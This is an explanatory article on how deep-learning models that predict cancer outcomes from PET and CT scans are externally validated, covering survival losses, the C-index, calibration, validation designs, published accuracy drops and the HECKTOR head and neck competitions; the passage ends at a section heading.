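# External validation of deep-learning models that predict cancer outcomes from PET and CT scans

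## What does a prognostic imaging model do, and what counts as external validation?

A prognostic model estimates a patient's risk of a future event, such as relapse or death, within a given time. Cancer doctors have long estimated this risk from tumour stage, age and general health. Researchers have since added the scan itself, and some now use deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn their own image features from past cases. *Handcrafted vs. Deep Radiomics vs. Fusion vs. Deep Learning* (Salmanpour, Mehrnia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 studies from 2020 to early 2025 that predicted cancer outcomes from PET or SPECT, two kinds of nuclear scan. Among the PET studies, 61% used radiomics, which relies on predefined numerical features of the tumour such as volume, shape and texture. Another 23% trained a deep network to predict the outcome directly from the image,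 and the remaining 16% fed features from a deep network into a simpler model.

About four in five of the PET studies relied on private data, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. A hospital considering such a model needs to know how it performs on patients whose data its developers did not have. External validation tests this directly by applying the finished model, unchanged, to patients from hospitals or trials that contributed nothing to its development.

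### What PET and CT measure

Before a PET (positron emission tomography) scan, staff inject a small amount of radioactive tracer. The scanner detects the gamma rays produced as the tracer decays, and a computer uses them to reconstruct a three-dimensional map of where the tracer went. The usual tracer in cancer care is FDG, a close relative of glucose that enters cells through the same transporters, so tissue with high metabolic activity appears bright. This includes many tumours, but the healthy brain and bladder also appear bright. The radioactive part of FDG has a half-life of about 110 minutes, and scanning generally starts about 60 minutes after injection (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025, *18F-FDG PET/CT for Oncological Patients*).

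The raw signal depends on how much tracer the patient received, how long ago, and how large the patient is. The standardised uptake value (SUV) corrects for all of this:

SUV = tissue activity concentration (Bq/mL) ÷ [injected dose (Bq) ÷ body weight (g)]

The dose in the formula is what remains at the start of the scan, after radioactive decay. The European guideline *FDG PET/CT* also subtracts what stayed in the syringe. If a 70 kg patient receives 280 million becquerels an hour before the scan, about 69% of that activity, or 192 million, is left when the scan starts. That is about 2,740 becquerels per gram of body weight. *Four-dimensional quantitative analysis using FDG-PET in clinical oncology* explains that if the tracer spread evenly through the body, every tissue would have an SUV of 1. A tumour at 27,400 becquerels per millilitre has an SUV of 10. Without the decay correction, the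 same tumour would have an SUV of just under 7.

CT measures how strongly each point in the body weakens X-rays. The values are in Hounsfield units, calculated as 1,000 × (μ − μ of water) ÷ μ of water, where μ is the attenuation. Water is therefore 0 and air about −1,000. In a combined PET/CT scan, the CT image shows the anatomy and is also used to correct the PET image for gamma rays that the body absorbs.

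### From the scan to a risk score

Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) built a typical model of this kind in *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*. They were mainly studying how to explain the model's predictions, and they chose a simple, well-tried design. They used scans of 651 people with head and neck cancer from HECKTOR, a public competition that pools PET/CT data from several hospitals. Each scan came with an outline of the primary tumour and the affected lymph nodes. The team cut out a cube 192 mm across, centred on the outline, and resampled it to voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 2 mm wide. They clipped the CT values to between −200 and 200 and the PET values to between 0 and 25, which removes differences within dense bone and among the highest PET values in tumours, and then rescaled both to run from 0 to 1.

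The CT, the PET and the outline then went into a convolutional network, which applies small filters to the image in successive layers. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to larger patterns. The network outputs a single number for each patient, the risk score. A higher score means an earlier expected relapse.

Other groups use a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares each patch with the others. In *DINOv2 for PET*, De Maeyer, Brackenier and colleagues (2026) first trained one on 4,194 PET scans without outcome labels. They then fixed its weights, compressed its features to 16 numbers per patient, and fitted a small survival model to those numbers, with or without clinical data such as age, treatment and tobacco use.

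Some models need a tumour outline. The outline is then effectively part of the model, so a test should use the kind of outline that the clinic will use. For example, *HERMES* (2026), an entry to the 2026 HECKTOR competition, derives lymph-node stage partly from the geometry of the outlines. In internal tests, its balanced accuracy was 0.897 with reference outlines and 0.720 with automatic ones.

### Censoring, and how a network learns despite it

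For many patients, nobody knows when or whether the event happened, because the study ended while they were well or they moved away. Statisticians call these patients censored, meaning that only a lower bound on their time to the event is known. Each patient's label therefore has two parts, a time and a flag for whether the event occurred at that time (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018, *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*). Developers cannot simply drop the censored patients, who make up 519 of the 651 in the HECKTOR data, because only patients who relapsed would remain.

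Five invented patients show how the arithmetic copes.

| Patient | Months followed | Outcome | Model's risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | relapse | 2.1 |
| B | 14 | relapse | 0.9 |
| C | 20 | left follow-up without relapse (censored) | 1.2 |
| D | 30 | relapse | 0.4 |
| E | 45 | relapse | 0.6 |

Training means adjusting the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the data. The most familiar choice comes from the Cox model, the standard regression method for survival times since 1972. In the form that *Practical Challenges in Differentially-Private Federated Survival Analysis of Medical Data* (2022) gives for neural networks, it reads:

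loss = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(gⱼ − gᵢ)

Here g is the risk score and n scales the total. The outer sum runs over the patients i who relapsed, and the inner sum runs over every patient j still under observation when patient i relapsed. At month 8 all five patients are under observation, and A's exponentiated score is 47% of the group's total. The closer that share is to 100%, the smaller the loss. At month 14 four patients remain, and B's share is only 27%, partly because C's score is so high. Patient C has no recorded relapse but is in the comparison group at months 8 and 14, so the loss uses all the information the record holds about C by pushing C's score down relative to those of A and B during training.

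The formula uses only the differences between patients' scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. This is why Haider and colleagues stress that a risk score is meaningful only when compared with other patients' scores. To turn a score into a probability, developers also need the baseline hazard, the underlying event rate over time, which they estimate from their own patients.

Discrete-time methods produce probabilities directly. The developer divides follow-up into intervals, such as years, and for each one the network outputs the chance of relapse among patients who have reached it without one. Suppose those chances are 10%, 20% and 30% for the first three years. The probability of a relapse in the third year is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 22%. A patient who left follow-up at the end of year two without a relapse contributes only the probability of getting that far, 0.9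 × 0.8, or 72%. Training raises the probabilities the network assigns to what was observed. *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (2019) works out this principle in full. DeepHit, described in the review *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023), combines two approaches by adding a ranking term to a discrete-time likelihood.

Whatever the loss function, each patient supplies only one time and one flag for whether the event was observed. A network that learns to outline tumours gets far more information from each patient. The cube that Ma and colleagues used contains 96 × 96 × 96 voxels, and an expert's outline labels all 884,736 of them as tumour or not tumour. Neighbouring voxels are nearly identical, so the labels carry much less information than their number suggests, but a single scan still contains hundreds of separate examples of the boundary between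 tumour and healthy tissue. A prognostic label does not indicate which part of the image mattered, or whether the cause of the relapse was visible at all.

The datasets contain even fewer events than patients. Only 132 of the 651 patients relapsed, and *BRACHIO* (2026), another entry to the 2026 competition, had 148 events among 727 patients, while a typical image network has millions of adjustable weights. De Maeyer and colleagues tested their method with smaller training sets on two other tasks but not on prognosis, because each fifth of the data held too few events. Freezing the network, as they did, is one response to the shortage. In *Multi-Task Multi-Scale Learning For Outcome Prediction in 3D PET Images*, Amyar, Modzelewski and Vera (2022) instead trained one network on several related tasks at once, and it did better than single-task networks.

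### Ranking patients and stating their risk

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by risk; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Frank Harrell's widely used version, a pair is comparable if the patient with the shorter time had the event. The five patients above form ten pairs. C left at month 20, so we don't know whether C relapsed before D or E, and those two pairs are excluded. Of the remaining eight, A relapsed first and has the highest score, so all four of A's pairs are correct. B relapsed before C, D and E but scores higher than only D and E, so two of those pairs are correct and one is wrong. D relapsed before E but has a lower score, so that pair is also wrong. The C-index is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

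This figure depends on small conventions, such as how the software scores ties. If D and E had identical scores, software that gives half a point for a tie would report 6.5 ÷ 8, or 0.81, and software that gives none would report 0.75. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025) found in *The C-index Multiverse* that R and Python software packages differ on such choices, so seemingly equal implementations return different values.

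Censoring also complicates external validation because it determines which pairs of patients are comparable. Two hospitals with different lengths of follow-up can therefore produce different C-indices for the same model, even if it ranks their patients equally well. Hajime Uno's version of the C-index gives extra weight to events at times when many patients had already left follow-up, and ignores events after a chosen point in follow-up. Its basic form assumes that leaving is unrelated to a patient's risk. De Maeyer and colleagues used Uno's version as their main measure because censoring in HECKTOR is heavy and varies by centre.

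For a yes-or-no outcome, such as relapse within two years, the matching measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a patient with the event gets a higher score than one without it. What counts as a good AUC depends on the disease. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that 0.8 may be high where strong predictors exist and 0.6 may be high where prediction is harder.

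The C-index and the AUC don't measure whether predicted risks are accurate. If a model gives one patient an 80% risk of relapse within two years and another 40%, and only the first relapses, it has ranked them correctly. But if only 40 of every 100 patients like the first relapse, and only 20 of every 100 like the second, both predicted risks are twice as high as they should be. Halving all the model's predictions would not change the ranking, so the C-index and the AUC would stay the same. Agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates is called calibration. Since nobody can observe one person's risk, researchers check calibration across many patients, for example by testing whether about 30% of those with a predicted risk near 30% relapsed.

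Riley and colleagues fitted a model of breast cancer recurrence to data from 1,546 patients from Rotterdam and applied it to 686 patients from a German study group. The C-index was 0.67, which they considered promising, but recurrence within five years was 27% more frequent than the model predicted. A rule to treat everyone above a fixed predicted risk would have missed some patients who needed treatment.

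### Kinds of validation

A model's score on its development data, the patients used to train it and to choose among its versions, is a very unreliable measure of its performance when those patients are few. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed this with data from 20,207 trauma patients and a model with 14 predictors, ten of which were noise. The AUC was 0.815 when they fitted the model to all the data. When they fitted it to small samples and tested it on those same samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

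In a **random split**, the developer sets aside some patients at random, trains the model on the rest and tests it on those set aside. This can reveal overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in the development data. It cannot show how the model would perform at another hospital, because the two groups differ in time and place only by chance, as *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* points out. Pooling patients from several hospitals does not solve this if the split ignores which hospital they came from. Ma and colleagues obtained a C-index of 0.66 on 163 randomly chosen HECKTOR patients, and a random draw of that size would normally leave patients from the same hospitals in the training set. Such a test set would also contain only about 33 relapses. Collins and colleagues add that a researcher who dislikes the result can repeat the split until the result improves.

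**Cross-validation.** The developer divides the patients into, for example, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. Testing on every patient makes the estimate steadier, but the patients still come from one source. The test is harder when all of a hospital's patients stay in the same part, and strictest when each part is a single hospital (leave-one-centre-out validation). De Maeyer and colleagues grouped the 651 HECKTOR patients by hospital, and their transformer reached a Harrell C-index of 0.610 from images alone. The two models differ in too many ways for the split to explain the whole gap from 0.66. The team also acknowledges a data leak, because the HECKTOR scans were among the 4,194 used to train the transformer initially. Those scans came without outcomes, but under a strict definition the hospitals had still contributed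 to development.

**Temporal validation** tests a model on later patients from the same hospital. A drop in accuracy can reveal that treatment or the mix of patients has changed. The design cannot show the effect of differences between hospitals, and the systematic review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* classes it as weak. Researchers still often call it external validation. Of the 40 studies reviewed in *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, seven had some external validation, and five of those seven had only tested later patients at the same institution.

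**Geographical validation** tests a model on patients from other hospitals, which have their own scanners, protocols, referral patterns and treatments. It can show whether the model remains accurate there. If accuracy drops, it cannot show by itself which difference was responsible, because the differences occur together. The test is stronger the more these patients differ from those used to develop the model, according to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*. A partner clinic with the same scanner and treatment policy provides a weak test.

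In **fully independent validation**, a separate team runs the model at hospitals that had no part in developing it. This also removes the developers' influence over which results are published; Collins and colleagues suspect that developers are less likely to publish a poor result for their own model. The team needs access to the model, which some owners refuse. Even a good result holds only for the places and years tested. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that no favourable external result justifies calling a model "externally valid", and that researchers should instead measure how its performance varies across many locations and over time.

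Methodologists disagree about when external testing should start. *PROGRESS 3* argues that performance in new patients is arguably all that matters. Collins and colleagues think that holding back one hospital's patients for testing usually wastes data, and that journals encourage small tests on convenient data when they require external validation in the first paper. They would train the model on all the data, validate it internally, and leave external testing to a later study. They accept a split for deep networks, which can be too slow to retrain hundreds of times, but only if both parts are very large. A dataset with 132 relapses in total is too small to split this way.

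### When an external test stops being external

Riley and colleagues define external validation as applying a model "as originally specified", with no refitting. A team can easily break this condition without changing the network. For example, the developers might call every patient with a score above 0.8 high-risk. If this cut-off separates patients poorly at a new hospital, the team might try others and find that 1.1 works well. The team has then used the new hospital's data to choose the cut-off, so the result at 1.1 is part of model development. The same is true if the team runs six versions of the network on the new data and reports the best result.

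A changed model may well be better, and recalibration, which adjusts the stated risks to local event rates, is often sensible, but the result is a different model. For that reason, *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models*, a systematic review, excluded studies that had added new predictors to a published model before testing it. The team with the new cut-off of 1.1 can still test the changed model externally, on patients from a hospital whose data were not used to choose that cut-off.

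## How much accuracy is lost at a new hospital?

Most imaging models are less accurate on patients from a new hospital. In published comparisons, the AUC or C-index typically falls by around 0.05 and sometimes by more than 0.10, though a few models score higher at the new hospital than at the original one. The size of the drop depends heavily on which internal score is used as the baseline. It often looks severe when compared with the score on the training patients, but some models show no drop when compared with their score on patients the developers held out at their own hospitals.

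### Reviews of many models

The best-known counts come from *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), a review of 83 studies, mainly of networks that diagnose disease from medical images. Of the 86 algorithms studied, 70 did worse on external data than on internal data. The decline was substantial for 24% of the algorithms, according to *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, an AuntMinnie news report on the review. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (Pozzi, D’Argenzio and colleagues, 2026) gives the drop in median AUC as 0.046.

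Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019 and could compare internal and external results in 77. Performance was 6% lower on external data on average, and individual results ranged from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. The studies used several different measures, so the 6% does not translate into a fixed loss of AUC. Most of the 535 studies used models to outline structures in images or sort images into classes, and only 27 had prediction as their main task.

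Prognostic models could well lose a different amount of accuracy than diagnostic ones, because they predict what will happen after treatment instead of detecting something already present in the scan. Models that infer whether a lung tumour carries an EGFR mutation, which affects the choice of drug, are somewhat closer to prognosis. *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer* (Lun, 2026) cites a review of 59 studies of such models, with a mean AUC of 0.84 in internal tests and 0.77 in external ones. Only 17 of the 59 reported an independent external test, so the two averages may describe different sets of models.

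External tests of prognostic models are scarce. *A Comprehensive Review on the Application of Artificial Intelligence* includes 16 studies of lung cancer recurrence, and only three had an external test. Pozzi and colleagues report that only 14% of 1,574 radiomics publications included an independent external test. The median study earned 31% of the possible points on a standard checklist of research quality. In a different sample, which had 116 studies, the median training set had 150 patients. Only 12 of these studies had enough patients by a recognised calculation, and the median shortfall was 268 patients.

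Pozzi and colleagues describe a PET radiomics model that predicted where head and neck cancer would recur after a second course of radiotherapy. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each outcome, fell from 84.5% to 70% in an external test on an independent group of patients. A new cut-off raised it to 78%, but that figure is for a modified model.

*Prognostic Evidence for Artificial Intelligence-Derived PET Tumour-Burden Biomarkers in Cancer* (Byun, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent review of PET evidence. It covers only prognostic models in which a network outlines the tumour, software adds up the volume, and the volume predicts the outcome. The review includes 35 reports and 36 models. Half of the models had undergone some external evaluation, but in some cases this covered only the outlines, and few teams had tested a fixed volume cut-off on new patients.

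A network can outline tumours well enough to rank patients, but an existing volume cut-off may not suit its measurements. Among 280 lymphoma patients from the REMARC study, the median tumour volume was 240 cm³ in the reference measurements and 110 cm³ in the automated ones. The best cut-off for the reference volumes, 242 cm³, puts about half the patients in the high-risk group, but it would put only a minority there if applied to the automated volumes. The AUC for progression or death within four years was 0.69 with the reference volumes and 0.63 with the automated ones.

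Byun and colleagues judged 50 of 62 assessments to be at high risk of bias from statistical analysis and reporting. A recurring reason was that researchers had chosen the cut-off using the outcomes it was meant to predict. The studies differed too much in patients, outcomes and cut-offs to be pooled, so the review gives no average loss of accuracy for these models.

### Three tests in lymphoma

A series of Amsterdam-led studies of diffuse large B-cell lymphoma comes closer to an answer. This aggressive cancer progresses or returns within two years of treatment in about a third of patients. The scans come from PETRA, a database that pools PET/CT images from separate clinical trials. Nearly all the patients received the same standard drug combination.

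The first network, described in *An artificial intelligence method using FDG PET to predict treatment outcome* (Ferrández, Golla and colleagues, 2023), uses maximum-intensity projections. These flatten the three-dimensional PET scan into front and side views, keeping only the brightest value along each line of sight. The network uses these views to estimate whether the disease will progress within two years. *A Systematic Review of the Applications of Deep Learning* reports that its AUC was 0.74 on a first external dataset.

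The AUC fell to 0.66 when Ferrández, Golla and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Prediction Model Using 5 External PET/CT Datasets*, tested the network, trained on 296 patients, on 836 patients from other trials. The network still did better than the International Prognostic Index, which had an AUC of 0.60. Doctors calculate that index from age, disease stage, general health, a blood test and the number of affected sites outside the lymph nodes.

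But a much simpler PET model did better than the network, with an AUC of 0.71. It used three measurements: the metabolic tumour volume, the greatest distance between the bulkiest lesion and any other, and the peak tracer uptake. Someone has to outline the tumours to obtain these measurements. Ferrández and colleagues therefore present the network, which needs no outlines, as a way to avoid that work with some loss of accuracy.

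Flattening a scan discards information, so the group next tried networks that take the full 3D volume as input. Ferrández, Wiegers and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting 2-year time to progression in diffuse large B cell lymphoma*, trained two of these networks on 636 scans from two trials. They trained the first on scans with everything except the lesions blanked out. The second started with the first network's weights and continued training on whole-body scans with the brain removed, so it can work at a new hospital without tumour outlines.

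The team set aside a fifth of the 636 patients and ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest. The final test used 496 patients from five other trials.

| AUC | Training | Validation folds | Held-out patients, same two trials | Five other trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion-only network | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.63 | about 0.65 |
| Whole-body network | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.64 | about 0.65 |
| Earlier projection network | – | – | – | 0.65 |
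| International Prognostic Index | – | – | – | 0.53 |

The lesion-only network scored about 0.13 lower on external patients than in validation, but the new hospitals do not seem to explain the drop. Its score had already fallen to 0.63 on held-out patients from the two trials that supplied its training data, and it fell no further on patients from five new trials. The whole-body network's scores were also almost the same on held-out and external patients.

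Differences in case mix between trials, which Ferrández and colleagues suggest as a reason for weaker test results, can't explain a drop within the same two trials. That drop may have occurred because developers often use validation scores to choose a network's design, which makes those scores too favourable. It could also be due to chance. The held-out group contained about 127 patients, of whom perhaps 23 progressed, and a standard formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.76. The published interval of 0.60 to 0.65 is far narrower because the team repeatedly drew 80% of its existing patients to calculate it, which understates how much a new group would differ. Still, the much larger external test gave nearly the same result as the held-out patients, so 0.78 was probably too high from the start.

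The average also combines trials with different results. In one of the five, GSTT15, the whole-body network reached 0.77, the lesion-only network 0.72 and the projection network 0.66. The team could only speculate that the reason was the spread of lesions or the way the scanners reconstructed the images. If GSTT15 had been the only external test, the whole-body network would have appeared to perform 0.13 better on external data than on the data used to develop it.

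The networks were not trained on the 496 test patients, but the researchers had worked with these patients' data before. The 2024 and 2025 studies each include 1,132 patients, and the 2025 study uses 340 more for training and 340 fewer for testing. The group therefore already knew how its projection network performed on these trials when it published the three-dimensional networks. This is a less serious problem than training on test patients, but a new set of trials would provide a more reliable test.

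### Lung cancer and other tumours

The apparent loss is larger for a lung cancer model that combines PET and CT with clinical, surgical and pathological information. *Thorax-encompassing multi-modality PET/CT deep learning model for resected lung cancer prognostication* (Christie, Romine and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which predicts survival without recurrence after surgery. The network receives the whole chest cavity rather than a tumour outline. The team trained it on 225 patients from their own institution, tuned it on 45 and tested it on 35. When they applied it to 195 patients from a second institution, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.66.

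The internal test had only 35 patients, so its 95% interval is wide, from 0.63 to 0.94. The external interval is 0.58 to 0.73. The two intervals are compatible with a true loss of nearly 0.30 or with no loss. A hospital can learn far more about what to expect from the external result than from the size of the drop.

Even at 0.66, the model divided the external patients into three groups with clearly different recurrence-free survival, while conventional staging did not separate them significantly. But the model had much more information than a stage contains, so the comparison does not show how much the scans contributed. Lun cites the drop as evidence that a single external test is not enough to establish how a model will perform across hospitals.

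Models that use CT alone show a similar range. Lun's review lists a lung cancer network with a C-index of 0.75 among 1,869 internal patients and 0.69 among 285 external ones. *End-to-end prognostication in pancreatic cancer by multimodal deep learning* reports a cross-validated AUC of 0.64 for a model that combined scans with clinical data. The AUC was 0.57 at one outside centre and 0.68 at another, so testing at only one of them would have shown either a loss or a gain, depending on the centre.

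When a model's score at a new hospital is compared with its training score, the decline reflects both overfitting and the change of hospital. In *Preoperative CT deep learning of tumor and visceral adipose tissue*, a network that predicts the recurrence of colorectal cancer had a C-index of 0.78 on its training patients and 0.68 and 0.72 in two external groups. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much each cause contributed to the decline.

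A lung cancer study allows a rough separation of the accuracy lost at a new hospital from the accuracy lost earlier. The CT network in *Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Tumor Radiomics and Mediastinal Adiposity Improves Survival Prediction* had a C-index of 0.94 in training, 0.87 in validation, 0.81 in the internal test and 0.76 in the external test. Of the total fall of 0.18, 0.13 occurred before external testing and 0.05 between the internal and external tests.

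### Models that held up better

The same lung cancer study also tested a much simpler predictor, the area of fat in the middle of the chest. On its own it was weaker than the network, but its C-index rose from 0.65 in training to 0.69 in the external test. A predictor based on a single measurement is less prone to overfitting. The three-measurement PET model for lymphoma had the same advantage, and it scored higher than the lymphoma network.

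Tumour volume is another simple predictor, and a network can measure it by outlining the tumour. As the previous section explained, outlines give a network far more to learn from per patient than survival times do. Byun and colleagues describe a head and neck cancer study in which researchers took the median expert-measured tumour volume from 585 patients and used it unchanged as the cut-off in an external group of 142. Patients above the cut-off died at 1.8 times the rate of the others when experts measured the volumes, and at 1.9 times the rate when the network did. This is a fair test of a fixed rule, but the researchers did not calculate the uncertainty in the difference between the two methods.

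A network that outlines tumours can also work on a cancer it wasn't trained on. In another study in the review, researchers applied a network trained on lymphoma and lung cancer to 50 people with breast cancer. Larger tumour volumes were associated with shorter survival, whether the network or an expert measured them. The C-index was 0.65 for the network and 0.69 for the expert. With 50 patients, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the study is also too small to show that the two perform equally well.

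In a larger head and neck study of 540 patients, the network's volumes predicted recurrence at one and three years about as well as volumes that doctors had drawn by hand, within a margin the researchers had set, but this did not hold at five years. Byun and colleagues read the accompanying code and found that it fitted a new prediction model to each kind of volume and then scored both models on the same data. The study therefore supports using automated outlines to obtain prognostic information, but it does not test a finished prognostic model on new patients.

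The highest external scores come from a different task, finding lung cancer in lymph nodes where doctors had not detected it. Lun's review includes a PET/CT network for this task, with a total sample of more than 3,000 people. For spread to the nearest group of nodes, its C-index was 0.96 in validation, 0.88 among external patients and 0.91 among patients enrolled prospectively. But the cancer is already in the nodes at the time of the scan, so the task resembles diagnosis, and the results are little evidence of how well a network can predict relapse years later.

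Some teams report that a model beat the existing clinical method, but not how much accuracy it lost. The ASCO Post's *External Validation Confirms Ability of AI Model to Stratify Recurrence Risk* describes a model that combines CT with routine clinical data to predict recurrence after lung cancer surgery. In an external test presented in 2025, the model did better than standard staging, especially in stage I disease. A doctor choosing between the model and staging may care more about that comparison than about the model's internal score.

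### What distorts the figures

Disappointing results often go unpublished. Pozzi and colleagues cite a sample of 149 radiomics papers from leading clinical radiology journals, only one of which reported a negative result. They also discuss Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. In research drawn mostly from psychology, 44% of Registered Reports had positive findings, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. The gap may be different in radiomics, but one negative result in 149 papers is hard to explain unless authors or journals favor positive results.

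Kelly and colleagues also suspected publication bias in their own data, because the external loss was 10% or less in 60 of their 77 comparisons. If developers tend not to publish models that do poorly at other hospitals, the average published loss understates the true one.

Inflated internal scores make the loss of accuracy at a new hospital look too large. Pozzi and colleagues describe how this happens when researchers add copies or near-copies of patients in a rare group before splitting the data. Almost the same patient can then be in both the training set and the test set. In one experiment, this error produced AUCs of up to 0.90 even though the outcomes were random. An external test of such a model would give an AUC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance, so the error would account for the entire apparent loss of up to 0.40.

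External validation results can depend on choices that papers rarely mention. In *Empirical evaluation of variability and multi-institutional generalizability of deep learning survival models*, Flannery, DeSilvio and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on CT scans from people with kidney cancer, using data on 525 patients from nine institutions. The external C-index was 0.56 when they divided the patients at random for development and 0.74 when they balanced the groups by patient characteristics. Different random starting weights also changed the results considerably. Reporting only the best of several versions would therefore understate the loss of accuracy.

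Many external groups are also too small to measure a loss of 0.05. Byun and colleagues discuss a lung cancer study that tested six models on 89 patients, eight of whom died within a year. The AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. With eight deaths, the formula above gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89 around the highest AUC, so we can't tell from these data which model is best or whether any of them works. The 89 patients were also scanned at the same centre as the development patients, so the study did not test the models at a new imaging site.

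The choice of patients affects the score. When the researchers in the same study drew smaller groups with a more even mix of cancer stages, the AUCs rose. A model can easily rank a patient with early cancer below one with widespread disease, so a group with many such pairs gives a high score. If nearly everyone has the same stage, the model has to find finer differences. A wider range of stages in the external group than in the development group can therefore hide a real loss of accuracy, and a narrower range can make a loss appear where there is none.

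Some external datasets are easy. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* cites an example from the 2022 review of diagnostic networks, a public set of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward cases. Yu and colleagues advise caution whenever a network does better on external data, because that data may be unrepresentative or there may be a leak between the internal and external datasets.

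Excluding scans can also make a test easier. The five outside lymphoma trials supplied 847 scans, and 496 remained after quality control and other selection rules. The team required, among other things, a normal range of tracer uptake in the liver and blood glucose below 11 mmol/L. These conditions are sensible for a measurement study. But a hospital that used the network routinely would have to decide what to do with patients whose scans did not meet them, and the published AUC does not cover those patients.

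The lymphoma test was hard in other respects. One of the five trials, HOVON-130, enrolled only people whose tumours had a rearranged MYC gene, a feature of more aggressive disease, which left less variation among patients for a model to detect. The clinical index scored 0.53 across the five trials, barely better than chance.

Scoring an established index on the same patients helps show whether their outcomes were hard to predict, but a model's lead over the index also varies with the patients. The projection network had an AUC of 0.66 on the 836 patients in the 2024 study and 0.65 on the 496 in the 2025 study. Its lead over the index doubled from 0.06 to 0.12 because the index's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.53.

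## What have the head and neck cancer competitions shown?

The best models in the HECKTOR competitions have reached a C-index of about 0.66 to 0.72 on patients whose outcomes the organisers kept hidden. Several entries scored well above that range in their developers' own tests, then scored lower on these patients. HECKTOR, short for "head and neck tumour", began in 2020 as a tumour-outlining contest at MICCAI, an annual conference on medical image computing. The organisers added outcome prediction in 2021 and held the contest again in 2022, 2025 and 2026. Most of the patients have cancer of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth, and received radiotherapy.

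The competitions avoid some of the problems that distort ordinary published results. Every team trains on the same patients from several hospitals, so no team has the advantage of better data. The organisers calculate the test scores themselves, and many of the test patients come from hospitals that supplied no training data. The published rankings also include weak results. In 2021, scores ranged from 0.529, barely better than chance, to 0.720. The record is still incomplete because the rankings include only teams that submit a paper. In 2021, 30 teams submitted predictions and 17 were ranked.

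### Results from 2021 to 2026

| Edition | Training patients with outcomes | Test patients with outcomes | Test hospitals | Best C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 224 | 101 | one new, one also in training | 0.720 |
| 2022 | 488 | 339 | two new, one also in training | 0.682 |
| 2025 | – | about 450 | three, including two new French groups | 0.66 |
| 2026 | 727 | about 400 | two new, one also in training | 0.658 (BRACHIO's score, not necessarily the best) |

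The 2021 winner, BioMedIA, averaged each patient's PET and CT into a single image and trained a small convolutional network on these images and clinical variables (Andrearczyk, Oreiller and colleagues, 2022, *Overview of the HECKTOR Challenge at MICCAI 2021*). The team then averaged the network's predictions with those of a Cox model that used only clinical variables. Four of the five best entries that year, including BioMedIA's, relied on deep learning.

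The full 2022 dataset had 524 training and 359 test patients from nine hospitals, slightly more than in the table because some did not qualify for the outcome task. A much simpler method won that year. *Overview of the HECKTOR Challenge at MICCAI 2022* (Andrearczyk, Oreiller and colleagues, 2023) describes how the winners, Rebaud and colleagues, used a network to outline the tumours and then calculated more than 2,400 radiomics features per patient. They kept features that ranked patients well individually and did not duplicate one another. They gave each feature a weight of +1 or −1, depending on whether high values went with early or late recurrence, and averaged the weighted features to get a risk score. They repeated this on random subsets of patients and features and combined the results. The method has few quantities to overfit because it does not estimate how much each feature matters.

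An even simpler entry from Xu and colleagues scored almost as high, at 0.658. It used two measurements, the number of affected lymph nodes and the total lesion glycolysis (tumour volume multiplied by average tracer uptake). Their larger radiomics models scored 0.645 and 0.648.

The deep networks entered in 2022 had some of the largest drops in performance. The runner-up, which combined a network with radiomics and clinical variables, fell from 0.77 in its developers' tests to 0.68 on the competition's test patients. Another network fell from above 0.75 to 0.646. Müller and colleagues extended the 2021 winning network, and their version scored 0.75 in validation but below 0.4 on the test patients. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that the model ranked patients in reverse order rather than at random. Other teams submitted predicted survival times instead of the risk scores the organisers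 wanted, which reverses the ranking, but the overview does not say whether that happened here.

*HEad and neCK TumOR (HECKTOR) 2025* (Saeed, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with data from more than 1,100 patients at ten hospitals. It had 35 registered teams and 15 final submissions. The 2026 edition asked for a single program that outlines the tumours, works out their stage and predicts recurrence.

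The best score fell from 0.720 to 0.66 between 2021 and 2025, but this is weak evidence that the models got worse, because the organisers changed the test each time. In 2021 the outcome was progression-free survival, measured from the scan, and tumour growth, new lesions and death from the cancer all counted as events. In 2022 the outcome was recurrence-free survival, measured from the end of radiotherapy, and the organisers included only patients whose cancer had disappeared completely after treatment. This excluded patients who did badly from the start, who may have been the easiest to identify.

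Hospitals' roles also changed between competitions. Lausanne supplied test patients in 2021 and training patients in 2022. HECKTOR's *Dataset Description* for 2025 shows that the organisers had moved part of the 2022 test set into the training data. By 2026, HECKTOR's *data download* page listed 398 established training cases from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, equal to the sum of its 198 training and 200 test cases in 2022.

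### Known and new hospitals in the same test

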